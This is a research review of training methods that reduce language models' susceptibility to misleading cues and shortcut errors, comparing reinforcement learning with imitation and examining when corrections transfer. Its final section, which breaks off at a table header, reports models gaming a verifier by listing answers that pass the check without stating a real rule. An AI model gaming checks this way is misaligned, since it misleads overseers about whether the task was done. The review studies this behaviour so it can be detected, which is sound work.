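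Another experiment gave the model a much stronger incentive to oppose the cue by making every cue in training wrong. Stability under misleading majority claims rose to 84.2%, slightly better than with balanced data. But under correct claims, stability fell from 90.4% to 71.2% because the model had learned to reject what the majority said. With balanced data, it fell only to 89.7%. The incentive to oppose the cue that remains with balanced data therefore seems to have done little harm on the cue used in training.

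### Results on trained and untrained cues

These are the test accuracies, in percent, before and after EIT:

| Model and cue | Right cue, before | Right cue, after | Misleading cue, before | Misleading cue, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, majority (trained) | 83.8 | 91.9 | 70.1 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, authority | 82.5 | 87.9 | 73.1 | 75.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, distraction | 78.8 | 77.5 | 45.9 | 85.0 |
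| Qwen3-1.7B, majority (trained) | 81.4 | 85.2 | 68.3 | 78.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, authority | 85.2 | 84.2 | 70.4 | 80.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, distraction | 80.5 | 81.9 | 70.8 | 77.1 |

Under misleading majority claims, the trained Qwen3-4B did better than larger untrained models from the same family. Qwen3-8B scored 72.5% and Qwen3-14B scored 75.2%.

Part of Qwen3-4B's gain is unrelated to cues, since its accuracy without any cue also rose, from 77.0% to 84.4%. The starting figure is oddly low, as the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B began at 84.3%. Training limited responses to 1,024 tokens, and these models often write more. If testing used the same limit, the untrained model may have lost points by being cut off before it answered, and EIT may have taught it to finish in time.

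The smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, therefore gives the clearer evidence of transfer. Its accuracy hardly changed without a cue, but rose by about 10 points with either a misleading majority claim or a misleading authority claim. A model that ignored cues would score about the same whichever option they supported. The gap in Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy between correct and misleading authority claims shrank from 14.8 points to 3.7, although it never saw an authority claim in training.

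For Qwen3-4B, the same difference grew from 9.4 points to 12.3. The model got better at questions with authority claims, but it depended on the claims slightly more than before. Three training runs with different random seeds all improved its stability under misleading authority claims, from 68.5% to an average of 73.7%. This gain is small compared with the gain on the trained cue.

The 39-point gain on misleading distractions is the largest in the study, but its baseline is doubtful. The untrained Qwen3-4B's two accuracies under distraction, 78.8% and 45.9%, are identical in the validation and test results, although the two sets differ in subjects and number of questions. A copying error would explain this. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, misleading distractions changed fewer than 4% of the untrained model's answers. But Qwen3-8B's accuracy also fell, from 79.6% without a cue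 to 60.3% with a distraction, so the weakness may be real on MMLU-Pro.

Training clearly failed to correct position bias, where swapping the options adds no text that the model could learn to ignore. Qwen3-4B's test accuracy fell from 93.2% to 90.4% when the correct option came first, and from 47.7% to 40.9% when it came second. On validation data, stability with the correct option second rose only from 30.1% to 43.0%.

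#### Other tests, and a correct authority

The trained model also did better on unseen test sets. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likeliest continuation of a short description, its accuracy rose from 69.0% to 72.5% under misleading majority claims. Under misleading authority claims, it rose from 26.5% to 43.0%, a large gain but still worse than guessing between two options. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters, trained in the same way, improved from 25.4% to 38.7% on misleading majority claims, the cue it was trained to resist, but was still wrong in most cases.

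Wang and colleagues worried that EIT might make a model reject good advice, so they gave Qwen3-4B authority claims that were always correct. These raised the untrained model's accuracy from 77.3% to 84.7%, and the trained model's from 76.7% to 89.3%. They take this as evidence that the trained model checks claims rather than rejecting them all. The gain is desirable if the model should accept correct advice, but it conflicts with their definition of epistemic independence, under which adding a cue should leave the model's answers, and therefore its accuracy, unchanged.

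The majority claims show a similar pattern. After training, a false claim lowered Qwen3-4B's test accuracy by only 1.1 points compared with no cue, but a correct one still raised it by 7.5. The model may respond to a claim by rechecking the option and accepting it only if it holds up. That would be better than ignoring cues, though it isn't what the theory predicts. With 432 questions, differences of this size are also partly noise.

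#### The comparison with imitation

Wang and colleagues also used supervised fine-tuning on examples of correct reasoning for the same questions. Under misleading majority claims, the fine-tuned Qwen3-4B was more accurate than the EIT model on validation data (72.4% against 68.7%) but less accurate on test data (80.5% against 83.3%, a difference of about 12 questions). This is weak evidence that reinforcement learning made this model more accurate under the trained cue. The EIT model's answers did change less when a cue was added, with stability under misleading claims of 80.0% against 68.8%.

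The difference is much bigger for Qwen3-1.7B because supervised fine-tuning cut its accuracy without a cue from 84.3% to 52.1%, about the level of guessing. That drop looks like general damage to the model, so we can learn little about cues from it.

In a sample of 50 per method, 89% of the fine-tuned model's responses contained phrases about independent judgement, but only 12% checked the answer by calculation or logical steps. Of the EIT model's responses, 72% contained such phrases and 91% checked the answer. One question asked for the smallest perfect square with three different prime factors, and the prompt included a claim that 61 people favoured 900, the correct answer. The fine-tuned model wrote that popular opinion should not influence its judgement and chose 100 without factorising any numbers.

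Wang and colleagues call this "performative independence" and suggest that imitation teaches the wording of careful reasoning without the substance. But the fine-tuned model's quoted responses repeat almost the same sentences across subjects, so its training examples may have been formulaic too. An earlier method suggests that imitating better examples gives a better result.

### Imitating answers given without the cue

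Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, used the model's own responses as the examples. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) has three steps:

1. The model answers a question that contains no cue, and the researchers save its chain of thought and answer.
2. They add a cue to the question, pointing to an option chosen at random.
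3. They fine-tune the model to give the saved response to the question with the cue.

EIT needs the correct answer to calculate the reward, but this method does not. Choosing the option at random serves the same purpose as EIT's even split. The cue is right no more often than chance, so the model can't learn that the cue is usually right or that opposing it is a good rule.

Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on one cue, a user's suggestion that some option is correct. They measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong option when a cue pointed to it than when there was no cue. For "Are you sure?" and option order, they counted how often the answer changed. As a control, they fine-tuned the same model on its own responses to questions without cues. The results, in percentage points, are:

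| Cue | Before | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (trained) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Example with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Black square beside an option | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Irrelevant fact about an option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Wrong answer planted as the model's own | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| Bet judged by its outcome | 34 | 33 | 25 |
| Argument for a wrong option | 67 | 72 | 59 |
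| Order of the options | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight untrained cues | 43 | 38 | 27 |

The trained cue lost 86% of its effect and the untrained cues lost 37% on average. The control accounts for about 5 of the 16 points in that average, so the cues in training probably caused the rest. As with EIT, the training failed on the order of the options. Arguments for a wrong option also kept most of their influence, perhaps because the model copies their flawed steps into its own reasoning.

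Varied wording helped the correction generalize to untrained cues. The training data included 64 paraphrases of the suggestion, placed at different points in the prompt. With only one version, the average reduction on untrained cues was 20% instead of 37%. When the researchers paraphrased the questions themselves, the BCT model's answers varied as much as the control's, so BCT didn't make the model less sensitive to changes in general. Its accuracy also fell from 52.4% to 45.0% on tasks that required it to repeat a user's mistake exactly.

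Irpan, Turner and colleagues later used BCT on Google's Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash (*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, 2025). The training made the models less likely to agree with a user's wrong answer and didn't reduce their general knowledge scores. The researchers trained and tested on the same kind of cue, so their results don't show whether the effect transfers to other cues.

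#### Reinforcement learning against BCT

The supervised baseline in the EIT experiments was not BCT, so those experiments can't show which of the two transfers better. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, made a closer comparison. Their method uses reinforcement learning to make a model choose the cued option as often with the cue as without it. Let $p$ be the share of rollouts that choose the option when the cue is present, and $p_0$ the share when it is absent. A rollout with the cue gets the reward

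$$r_i = -(p - p_0)(T_i - p)$$

where $T_i$ is 1 if the rollout chose the cued option and 0 if it didn't. If the model chooses that option 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without it, a rollout that chooses it gets −0.21 and any other rollout gets +0.14. Once the two rates are equal, the reward is zero. The reward therefore stops pushing before the model begins to oppose the cue, a safeguard that EIT's reward lacks.

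They trained two models with one cue, an argument for a wrong option, and tested them on five others. BCT reduced the effect of the trained cue more than reinforcement learning did. On the untrained cues, the two methods did equally well with Llama 3.1 8B, but only reinforcement learning helped GPT-OSS-20B. BCT made that model more likely to stand by a wrong answer planted earlier in the conversation, which cancelled its gains on the other untrained cues. Reinforcement learning needed 64 questions, compared with about 2,000 for BCT, but it took 256 rollouts per question.

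*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) trained two small models with both of these methods and two others, using the same data. The reinforcement learning method again transferred best to untrained cues. On one model, though, much of its lead came from a new tendency to answer D, which makes a model look resistant to any cue that points to another letter.

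They also tested cues that named the correct answer, which earlier evaluations of these methods had left out. On questions that a model got wrong without help, correct cues lost about as much influence as misleading ones, as expected when a model ignores cues altogether. To follow only the correct cues, a model needs something else in the question that it can use to identify them. Gupta and colleagues tried to teach models to do this by using the correct labels to build BCT's training examples, but this mostly weakened the whole correction.

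The cue's position also mattered. In training, the cue came before the question. On Llama 3.1 8B, one of the methods removed 82% of the influence of misleading cues placed before the answer options, but only 17% of the influence of similarly strong cues placed after them. These models answered with a single letter and no chain of thought, so the figures may not apply to reasoning models. But the tests of EIT have a similar gap. Wang and colleagues always put the majority claims after the options, and they acknowledge that they didn't vary the placement systematically.

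#### Why one cue can affect others

*Many Biases, One Circuit* suggests that transfer between cues could occur because different cues affect a model through the same attention heads, components that carry information from one part of the text to another. Gupta and colleagues took cases where a cue had made a model abandon a correct answer, and reset eight heads to the state they had without the cue. In three models, this restored 69% to 92% of the correct answers across four types of cue. Resetting eight randomly chosen heads restored at most 8%.

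If different cues affect the answer through the same few heads, training that weakens this effect for one cue could weaken it for the others. Reordering the options adds no hint for the heads to pass on, which would fit the failures on position. But this evidence comes from models answering multiple-choice questions directly, and the same heads played only a modest role in free-form answers. Nobody has examined an EIT-trained model in this way. The explanation also gives little reason to expect transfer to the surgeon riddle, where the cue is the wording of the whole question rather than a hint attached to one option.

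### Training a model to test its own guess

The misleading influence can also be the model's own first guess. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) studied confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports existing beliefs. They adapted a 1960 psychology experiment in which people see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and try to find the rule behind them by proposing other triples. Someone who suspects "numbers that go up by two" might try 8, 10, 12 and learn that it fits. The real rule is only that the numbers increase, so the mistake would show up only if the person tried a triple that breaks the suspected rule, such as 1, 2, 7.

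Language models also preferred tests that agreed with their current guess. Prompting them to pick a property of the last triple and propose a new triple with the opposite property raised the average success rate from 42% to 55% across six models with a thinking mode.

Jhaveri and colleagues then trained this behaviour into two Qwen3 models. They collected responses written with the helpful prompt and used supervised fine-tuning to teach the models to respond the same way without it. The training examples included only the turns in which the model proposed a test, and they came from failed games as well as successful ones, so the training taught a way of searching without selecting for right answers. BCT works on the same principle, but it takes responses written without a harmful cue and teaches the model to give them when the cue is present.

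The fine-tuned models did about as well on new number rules as the original models did with the prompt. They also improved on a different task, working out which objects switch on a machine, though less than the original models did when given a version of the prompt written for that task.

The behaviour also seemed to help with mathematics. The models had up to five more attempts at a problem after being told their answer was wrong. The fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model eventually solved 60% of the problems on AIME 2025, compared with 33% for the original, and 40% on the harder BeyondAIME set, compared with 30%. The gains for the 32-billion-parameter model were small and not statistically significant.

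These results are evidence against the idea that imitation can teach only the wording of good reasoning, but the mathematics result needs a control like the one Chua and colleagues used. The fine-tuned models were compared only with the original models, so some of the gain could come from fine-tuning a model on its own long responses, regardless of the strategy in them. AIME 2025 also has only 30 problems, and the final scores include problems solved on the first attempt, when there was no wrong answer to reconsider.

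## When the correction carries over to other problems

A model that has learned to resist one cue sometimes resists others too, as the experiments with majority and authority claims showed. The problems can also change, and a correction may carry over to them at three distances:

- New instances of the trained problem. A model trained on some altered riddles meets other altered riddles.
- New problem families that need the same skill. The altered medical case, in which the parents have already agreed to the transfusion, isn't a riddle, but it also requires noticing a changed fact.
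- Different domains. A model trained on puzzles takes a mathematics exam, where the subject and the form of the answers are both new.

Most of the research measures general skill, such as accuracy in mathematics, rather than whether training removed a specific error. If puzzle training raises a mathematics score, some skill has carried over, but the model may still answer "mother" to the altered surgeon riddle.

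### Old cards with new values

The claim that reinforcement learning carries over better than imitation comes from Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained Llama-3.2-Vision, an 11-billion-parameter model, on a card game that required combining the values of four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but the test prompt stated that they counted as 11, 12 and 13. They also had the model navigate city streets, naming its moves by compass direction in training and as "left" or "right" in the test.

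Both methods started from the same fine-tuned model and used the same amount of computation. These are the scores under the new rules, as the percentage of card games solved or of navigation steps chosen correctly:

| Task | Starting model | After more imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
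| Navigation, with images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

Imitation made every score worse, and on text navigation it nearly destroyed an ability the model already had. Reinforcement learning improved every score, though the model still lost about 85% of the card games. The improvement depended on feedback from a program that checked each answer and let the model try again. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy under the new card rule by 6 points with up to ten checks, but by only 0.5 points with a single check.

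This study is more relevant than most because a model that counts the jack as 10 after reading that it is worth 11 is making a short-circuit error. But neither method gave the model a reason to read the rule, because the jack was worth 10 in every training example and a model that ignored the stated value could still earn full reward. Reinforcement learning may only have done less damage to an existing habit of reading the rule. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) makes a related criticism, that many of these comparisons measure whether training preserves old abilities rather than whether it adds new ones. Chu and colleagues also found that a model with too much fine-tuning on the old card rule kept using that rule after reinforcement learning.

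Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, looked for the reason why imitation failed. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Their Sokoban training data always called the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right", while the test prompts gave them new names, such as "1" for up. They also ran a trick test, in which the prompt gave new names but the program accepted only the old ones. A model that reads the prompt should fail this test. The success rates for Qwen2.5-7B, in percent, were:

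| Training | Old names | New names (three sets) | Trick test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating answers | 98 | 0 | 93 |
| Imitating answers, varied names | 91 | 84–92 | 0 |
| Imitating reasoning | 100 | 22–80 | 3 |
| Imitating reasoning, varied names | 100 | 97–100 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 90 | 55–76 | 0 |

The model that imitated answers could play Sokoban well and had only stopped reading the names. Using random names in the training examples fixed this, because the model then had to read the prompt to produce the right move. On larger boards with two boxes, however, varied names alone didn't help. The success rate was 19% for the model that imitated answers, 9% with varied names, and 40% with both varied names and reasoning.

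These results show that imitation can do more than memorise, but they don't show that it beats reinforcement learning. The reasoning examples came from a Qwen3-8B model that Lin and colleagues had already trained on the same games by reinforcement learning. They report no reinforcement learning run with varied names, so the two methods didn't get equally good data. They also chose the best version of each model by its test scores, which inflates the results for all of them.

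*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) studies models that handle images and also looks for an explanation in the data. It tries to close the gap by filtering the training examples. Developers often use imitation first and reinforcement learning afterwards. Chu and colleagues needed to start with imitation because their untuned model's output rambled so much that the program couldn't find the answers in it. But *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, says that starting with imitation helps only under some conditions, and cites work in which it impaired the later reinforcement learning.

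### New families of programming problems

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces DELTA, a benchmark that generates programming problems from templates so that researchers can control exactly how the test problems differ from the training problems. The main experiments used Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters.

Some of the problems come from Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game about factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. Sun and colleagues invented a new programming language for it, so the model couldn't have seen any solutions. In one family of problems, the program must accept a robot if its tape contains a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B solved none of these problems in 128 attempts each, and it did not improve with ordinary GRPO training.

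Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. After about 100 steps, they switched to rewarding only fully correct programs. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%. They had trained the model on 742 problems and tested it on 100 others, so the skill carried over to new instances. The result is also evidence for the optimistic side in the dispute over whether reinforcement learning can teach models new abilities, although the same partial credit did not help on a harder family of Manufactoria problems.

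For tests at greater distances, Sun and colleagues had the model write programs that simulate balls bouncing inside moving or rotating boxes. They trained it on 6,000 of the easiest problems, 1,000 from each of six families, and then varied the test in three ways:

| Change in the test | Fully correct programs after training |
|---|---|
| None (easiest level) | 70–85% |
| Same families, slightly harder | 50–75% |
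| Same families, medium difficulty | 15–50% |
| Same families, hard | below 10% |
| Two trained features combined | 60–70% |
| Special motions, such as a path that repeats perfectly | near 0% |

The success on combinations is striking because the model had almost never solved such problems before training. Sun and colleagues suggest that code makes combining skills easier, since a program can join the part that rotates the box to the part that applies gravity. They think the model failed on special motions because those problems need a new kind of solution. Another possibility is that the programs were approximations that worked on ordinary paths, since a fully correct simulator should also handle a repeating path.

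Distance alone doesn't explain which families help each other. In another experiment, the model trained on basic Manufactoria problems, then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty, and finally on the tape-sequence problems. Training on matching colour patterns led to near-complete mastery of the final problems, while training on problems that treated colours as binary digits left the success rate low. Matching patterns is similar to finding a sequence, so the training problems probably need to share a method with the target. But this is a single comparison, and Sun and colleagues proposed this explanation after seeing the result.

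#### Hundreds of problem types

Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026), in *RLVE*, tested the effect of variety on a larger scale. They wrote 400 programs, each generating unlimited problems of one type and checking the answers. The types include sorting lists, solving Sudoku puzzles and finding routes through networks. They set aside 50 types for testing and trained four models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the others.

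In all four models, every increase in the number of training types improved accuracy on the 50 unseen types. The amount of data can't explain this, because even a single type supplies unlimited problems and the training was otherwise identical. This is the best evidence that variety helps a skill transfer to new families of problems. But the same team wrote all 400 types and drew on the same kinds of sources, so some of the unseen types probably resemble trained ones.

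Zeng and colleagues also raised the difficulty as the model improved. A program moved on to harder problems once the model answered 90% of the current hardest ones correctly. When the difficulty was fixed at a low level, every rollout was soon correct and learning stopped. When it covered a wide fixed range, many problems were too easy or too hard to produce both right and wrong rollouts. When models trained on all 256 problem types, rising difficulty consistently beat a fixed range that included every level the models had reached.

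### From puzzles to mathematics

In *LogicPuzzleRL*, Wong, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained a model on seven kinds of logic puzzle, including Sudoku, magic squares and puzzles about liars and truth-tellers, then tested it on seven mathematics benchmarks. Its average score rose from 44.5% to 48.2%. Training on a single kind of puzzle gave smaller gains, and training on zebra puzzles alone, in which the solver works out who lives in which house, lowered the average to 44.0%.

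The average is misleading, though, because it gives every benchmark the same weight. The whole gain came from the three smallest:

| Benchmark | Before | After all seven puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.3 | 20.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 47.5 | 55.0 |
| Gaokao 2024 | 33.0 | 47.3 |
| GSM8K | 92.3 | 91.6 |
| MATH | 66.3 | 67.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 32.6 | 31.9 |
| Minerva-MATH | 26.5 | 24.3 |

The gain on AIME 2024 is two problems out of 30, and the gain on AMC 2023 is three problems. The gain on the Gaokao questions is larger, about 13 out of 91. On the other four benchmarks, the average fell by 0.7 points. Wong and colleagues also rewarded correct intermediate steps and good formatting, so this isn't a test of outcome rewards alone. These results are weak evidence that puzzle training improves performance in mathematics generally.

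Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, ran a better-controlled test with OLMo3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned it on a stronger model's correct solutions to four kinds of puzzle. They then used GSPO, a variant of GRPO, on the same kinds of puzzle, with partial credit for partly correct boards. No mathematics problems appeared in either stage. These are its pass@1 and pass@32 scores on two sets of mathematics problems, in percent:

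| Stage | OlymMATH-Hard, pass@1 | OlymMATH-Hard, pass@32 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.5 | 16.0 | 9.4 | 34.0 |
| After imitation | 2.7 | 23.0 | 27.0 | 73.1 |
| Imitation, then GSPO | 2.8 | 29.0 | 29.6 | 75.4 |
| Imitation, then GSPO with a novelty bonus | 3.2 | 36.0 | 28.5 | 76.7 |

Puzzle training clearly improved the model's performance in mathematics, but most of the gain on AIME came from fine-tuning it to imitate a teacher. The model had written short solutions, and fine-tuning taught it to write long ones that included checks and second attempts. Reinforcement learning then raised single-attempt scores by 2.6 points on AIME and by almost nothing on OlymMATH-Hard.

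GSPO also narrowed the kinds of reasoning the model used. Maniparambil and colleagues trained a classifier to label each passage of a solution, for example as calculating, checking, proposing a hypothesis or backtracking. On OlymMATH-Hard, GSPO increased calculation from 4.6 to 8.1 passages per solution and checking from 4.0 to 5.6. Hypotheses fell from 2.0 to 0.6, and backtracking from 0.41 to 0.08. On the training puzzles, hypotheses and backtracking almost disappeared. Maniparambil and colleagues suggest that once a model usually picks the right approach to a puzzle, trying alternatives earns it little extra reward.

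The loss could matter for short-circuit errors. A model that starts an altered riddle with the solution to the famous version needs to abandon that solution, and training on problems where the first approach usually works could make it less likely to do so.

The novelty bonus was meant to prevent this by giving extra reward to correct rollouts whose wording was unlikely under the model from before GSPO. Backtracking returned to its earlier level, hypotheses partly recovered, and pass@32 on OlymMATH-Hard rose from 29% to 36%. That gain could easily be chance, since the benchmark has only 100 problems. The model with the bonus solved 16 that the model without it missed, and missed 9 that the model without it solved. Only 3 of the 24 successful solutions to those 16 problems contained the recovery patterns that are supposed to explain the gain.

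Zeng and colleagues found broader gains when they trained on all 400 of their problem types. They took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving on its original training data and raised its average on six benchmarks of mathematics, programming and logic by 3.37 points. Continuing the original training added 0.49 points and used over three times as much computation. Almost any new data might have done better than data the model had stopped improving on. A fairer comparison started from a model with no earlier reinforcement learning on reasoning, and there training on the 400 types beat training on 103,000 mathematics problems by about 2 points.

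#### From mathematics to other subjects

In the most recent comparison, however, reinforcement learning carried over to other tasks better than imitation did. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other tasks, including science questions and planning. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on those tasks from 33.8% to 43.8%. Training the model to imitate one correct solution per problem raised its mathematics scores about as much, but it did worse on the other tasks.

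Hou and colleagues gave imitation eight rollouts per problem, the same number reinforcement learning had used. With about 138,000 examples, including many with wrong answers, imitation did as well as reinforcement learning on the other tasks. It did better when 90% of the examples came from the model trained by reinforcement learning and 10% from a larger model. Developers would still have to run reinforcement learning first to produce that mixture.

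Some of the measured transfer may come from changes in answer format. On MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options, the original model scored 9.2% and the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 45.7%. Some of the imitation models scored about 1%. Guessing would score about 10%, so the low scores probably mean that the grading program couldn't find the models' answers. MMLU-Pro alone accounts for about 3 points of the 10-point average gain from reinforcement learning.

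### The role of pretraining

Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, argue that GRPO only strengthens what pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, already favoured. Their theorem concerns the best possible result of training with a right-or-wrong reward and a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting from the original model. If the original model answers a question correctly with probability $Q$, the optimal one does so with probability

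$$Q_{\text{new}} = \frac{aQ}{1-Q+aQ}, \qquad a = e^{1/\beta}$$

In other words, training multiplies the odds of a right answer by $a$. If $Q$ is zero, it stays zero.

This limits transfer much less than it seems to. With the $\beta$ of 0.04 from *DeepSeekMath*, $a$ is about 72 billion, so even a one-in-a-million success rate could in theory rise to nearly 100%. In practice, the number of rollouts is a much tighter limit. The theorem also leaves out the effect that transfer depends on. Its formula treats each question separately, but a real model uses the same parameters for all questions, so training on one can change its answers to another.

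Ni and colleagues trained models with 45 million parameters from scratch, so they knew everything in the training data. The models transformed short strings of characters, either by replacing each character according to a fixed table or by moving the first character to the end. The researchers pretrained the models on 67 million examples, fine-tuned them briefly, and then applied GRPO using another 1,000 examples.

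When pretraining had included no examples of a new type, accuracy on it was usually 0% and stayed there, even when GRPO trained on that type directly. A small share of such examples in pretraining changed this:

| New type of problem | Share of pretraining at the largest gain | Largest gain from GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Three steps instead of one or two | 33.3% | 39 points |
| Seven characters instead of five or six | 12.5% | 21 points |
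| The same task in another alphabet | 25% | 30 points |
| Replacing and moving combined | 2.5% | 10 points |

Transfer from one problem type to another was much rarer. Practice on two-step problems improved performance on three-step ones, but practice on one-step problems didn't. Practice in one alphabet worsened performance in the other. GRPO needed earlier exposure to a problem type, with one exception. Models that had seen only two-step and three-step problems gained 6 points on one-step problems, presumably because every longer problem contains a single step.

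Prior exposure may partly explain why these results seem to contradict the DELTA study, where Qwen3-4B combined separately trained features without practice. Qwen3-4B had read a great deal of ordinary code, in which programmers constantly combine parts, while Ni's models had never seen any combination. DELTA's warm-up also gave the model partial credit when no rollout fully succeeded. In both studies, training needed something to build on, and DELTA shows that developers can sometimes supply it.

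Ni and colleagues also ran GRPO on ordinary language models. Qwen2.5-7B gained 31.2 points on a mathematics test and 5.2 on a set of pharmacology questions, while Llama-3.1-8B gained 1.4 and 16.7. Differences in pretraining could explain the contrast, but neither developer has published the full training data.

### Conditions for transfer

Variety in the training problems has the firmest support, but the problems must vary the fact that the model ignores. Zeng and colleagues isolated the effect of variety in four models, and Lin and colleagues showed that it can remove a specific failure to read the prompt. Chua and colleagues' result with paraphrased cues fits the same pattern.

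Training on problems of mixed difficulty clearly helps a model learn, both in Zeng's experiments and in Ran-Milo and colleagues' work on simplicity mass. There is less evidence that it extends transfer to other problems. Sun and colleagues trained a model on easy problems only, and it succeeded less often as the test problems got harder, but they didn't compare it with a model trained on mixed difficulties for the same task. None of these experiments varied the strength of a misleading cue.

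In nearly every success, the model also had part of the skill already or gained it in a first stage of training. The evidence supports this well as a practical rule, though the Manufactoria result shows that the starting success rate can be too low to measure. Most short-circuit errors should meet this condition, as the altered surgeon riddle does.

There is less evidence that the training problems must share a method with the new ones. That evidence comes mainly from the two intermediate families in Manufactoria and from failures that have other possible explanations. The evidence that reinforcement learning generally works better than imitation is weaker still, since its advantage shrank or vanished when imitation training used more examples or more varied ones.

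For the surgeon riddle, Lin's results suggest training the model on many versions in which the surgeon may be the father, the mother or a stranger, so that the familiar wording doesn't predict the answer. The model would probably then do better on new versions. None of these studies tested whether it would also take into account that the parents in the medical case had already agreed.

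## How training can fix only the tested questions

Training can raise a model's score on the questions that test for a shortcut error without fixing the error. The model may have learned to respond to surface features of the questions, or to give answers that satisfy the checking program without solving the problem. The gain may also come from the format of the answers, or from test questions the model had already memorised. Researchers may also have tested the model on the same examples they trained it on.

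### Behaviour tied to the look of the prompt

When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was wrong and then gave 13 as the right answer. It could evidently do the sum, but something about the question triggered the error. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces errors like this to post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Developers assemble the data for this stage from many sets, each meant to teach one behaviour, such as writing code or refusing harmful requests. If the prompts in a set also share a style, the model can learn to produce the behaviour whenever a prompt has that style.

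To find such failures, Murray and colleagues wrote a program called SURF. It starts from a description of a failure, such as wrongly contradicting the user, and a long list of prompt features, such as "the query is in Russian". A language model writes prompts that combine up to five features, the model under test answers them, and a third model rates how badly each answer fails. Features of the prompts with the worst answers get more weight in the next round. By the end, 52% of the prompts that SURF had selected for Haiku 4.5 produced an unjustified contradiction, compared with 9% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 85% for the open model Tülu 3. Because SURF searches for prompts that cause failures, these percentages are not error rates in ordinary use. Rewording the prompts lowered the failure rate only slightly, so the failures weren't flukes.

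Tülu 3's developers published its training data, so Murray and colleagues could look for causes. A second program, TURF, finds the training responses most similar to the faulty one and counts the features their prompts share. One set of about 11,000 prompts teaches the model to push back against users. About 250 of these ask about inventions that never happened, such as James Watt's invention of the airplane, and the model learns to deny that they happened. When tested, it also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod.

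To confirm the cause, they trained models on different mixtures of the data. Removing the questions about false inventions, or adding questions about real ones, made the models deny fewer true facts. Every version still rejected more than 90% of the false inventions, so a test with only false inventions would have missed the problem. An ordinary test would likewise miss the problem in a model that always says "drive". Training on a few hundred altered surgeon riddles could do similar damage if the answer were always "father".

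Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily remove such a habit. In one of Tülu 3's mathematics sets, 23% of the prompts contained LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics sets. Most of that set's solutions also called a Python algebra library. Tülu 3 can't run Python, so it makes up the library's output, often wrongly. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to ordinary problems without changing their meaning, the model called the library 50% more often and its accuracy fell. The habit remained after Tülu 3's RLVR training on mathematics. An outcome reward should discourage a habit that lowers accuracy, but it can do so only on training questions where some rollouts show the habit and others don't.

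A prompt's layout can also shorten the chain of thought. Murray and colleagues formatted 1,500 logic questions like the data-extraction tasks in Tülu 3's training data, which call for short answers. Tülu 3 then wrote 70% fewer tokens, often only a single word, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B, which had not been trained on that data, was barely affected. A correction that depends on careful reasoning could fail in the same way when a prompt is formatted like a short-answer task.

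TURF traces failures only to the examples used for supervised fine-tuning. Murray and colleagues have early evidence that later reinforcement learning can weaken or strengthen the habits those examples create, but they can't yet predict which will happen.

### Answers that pass the check without following the rule

An outcome reward reinforces whatever the checking program accepts. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied this with puzzles about trains. The model reads descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and has to write a rule that separates them, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". A program applies the rule to the trains and checks that it classifies each one correctly. But a model can also pass by listing the answers, with train 0 eastbound, train 1 westbound and so on, which is useless for classifying any other trains.

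Helff and colleagues detect such lists by checking each answer a second time, on a copy of the puzzle in which the trains and cars have new names. The colours and other properties stay the same, so a real rule still works. A list fails because the trains it names no longer exist. The model doesn't have to answer again, so the test also works on commercial models whose reasoning is hidden.

Here are the results for some of the models on 1,000 puzzles, of which the last 250 were the hardest:

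| Model | Hardest puzzles solved with a real rule | Answers that passed only the first check |
|---|---|---|
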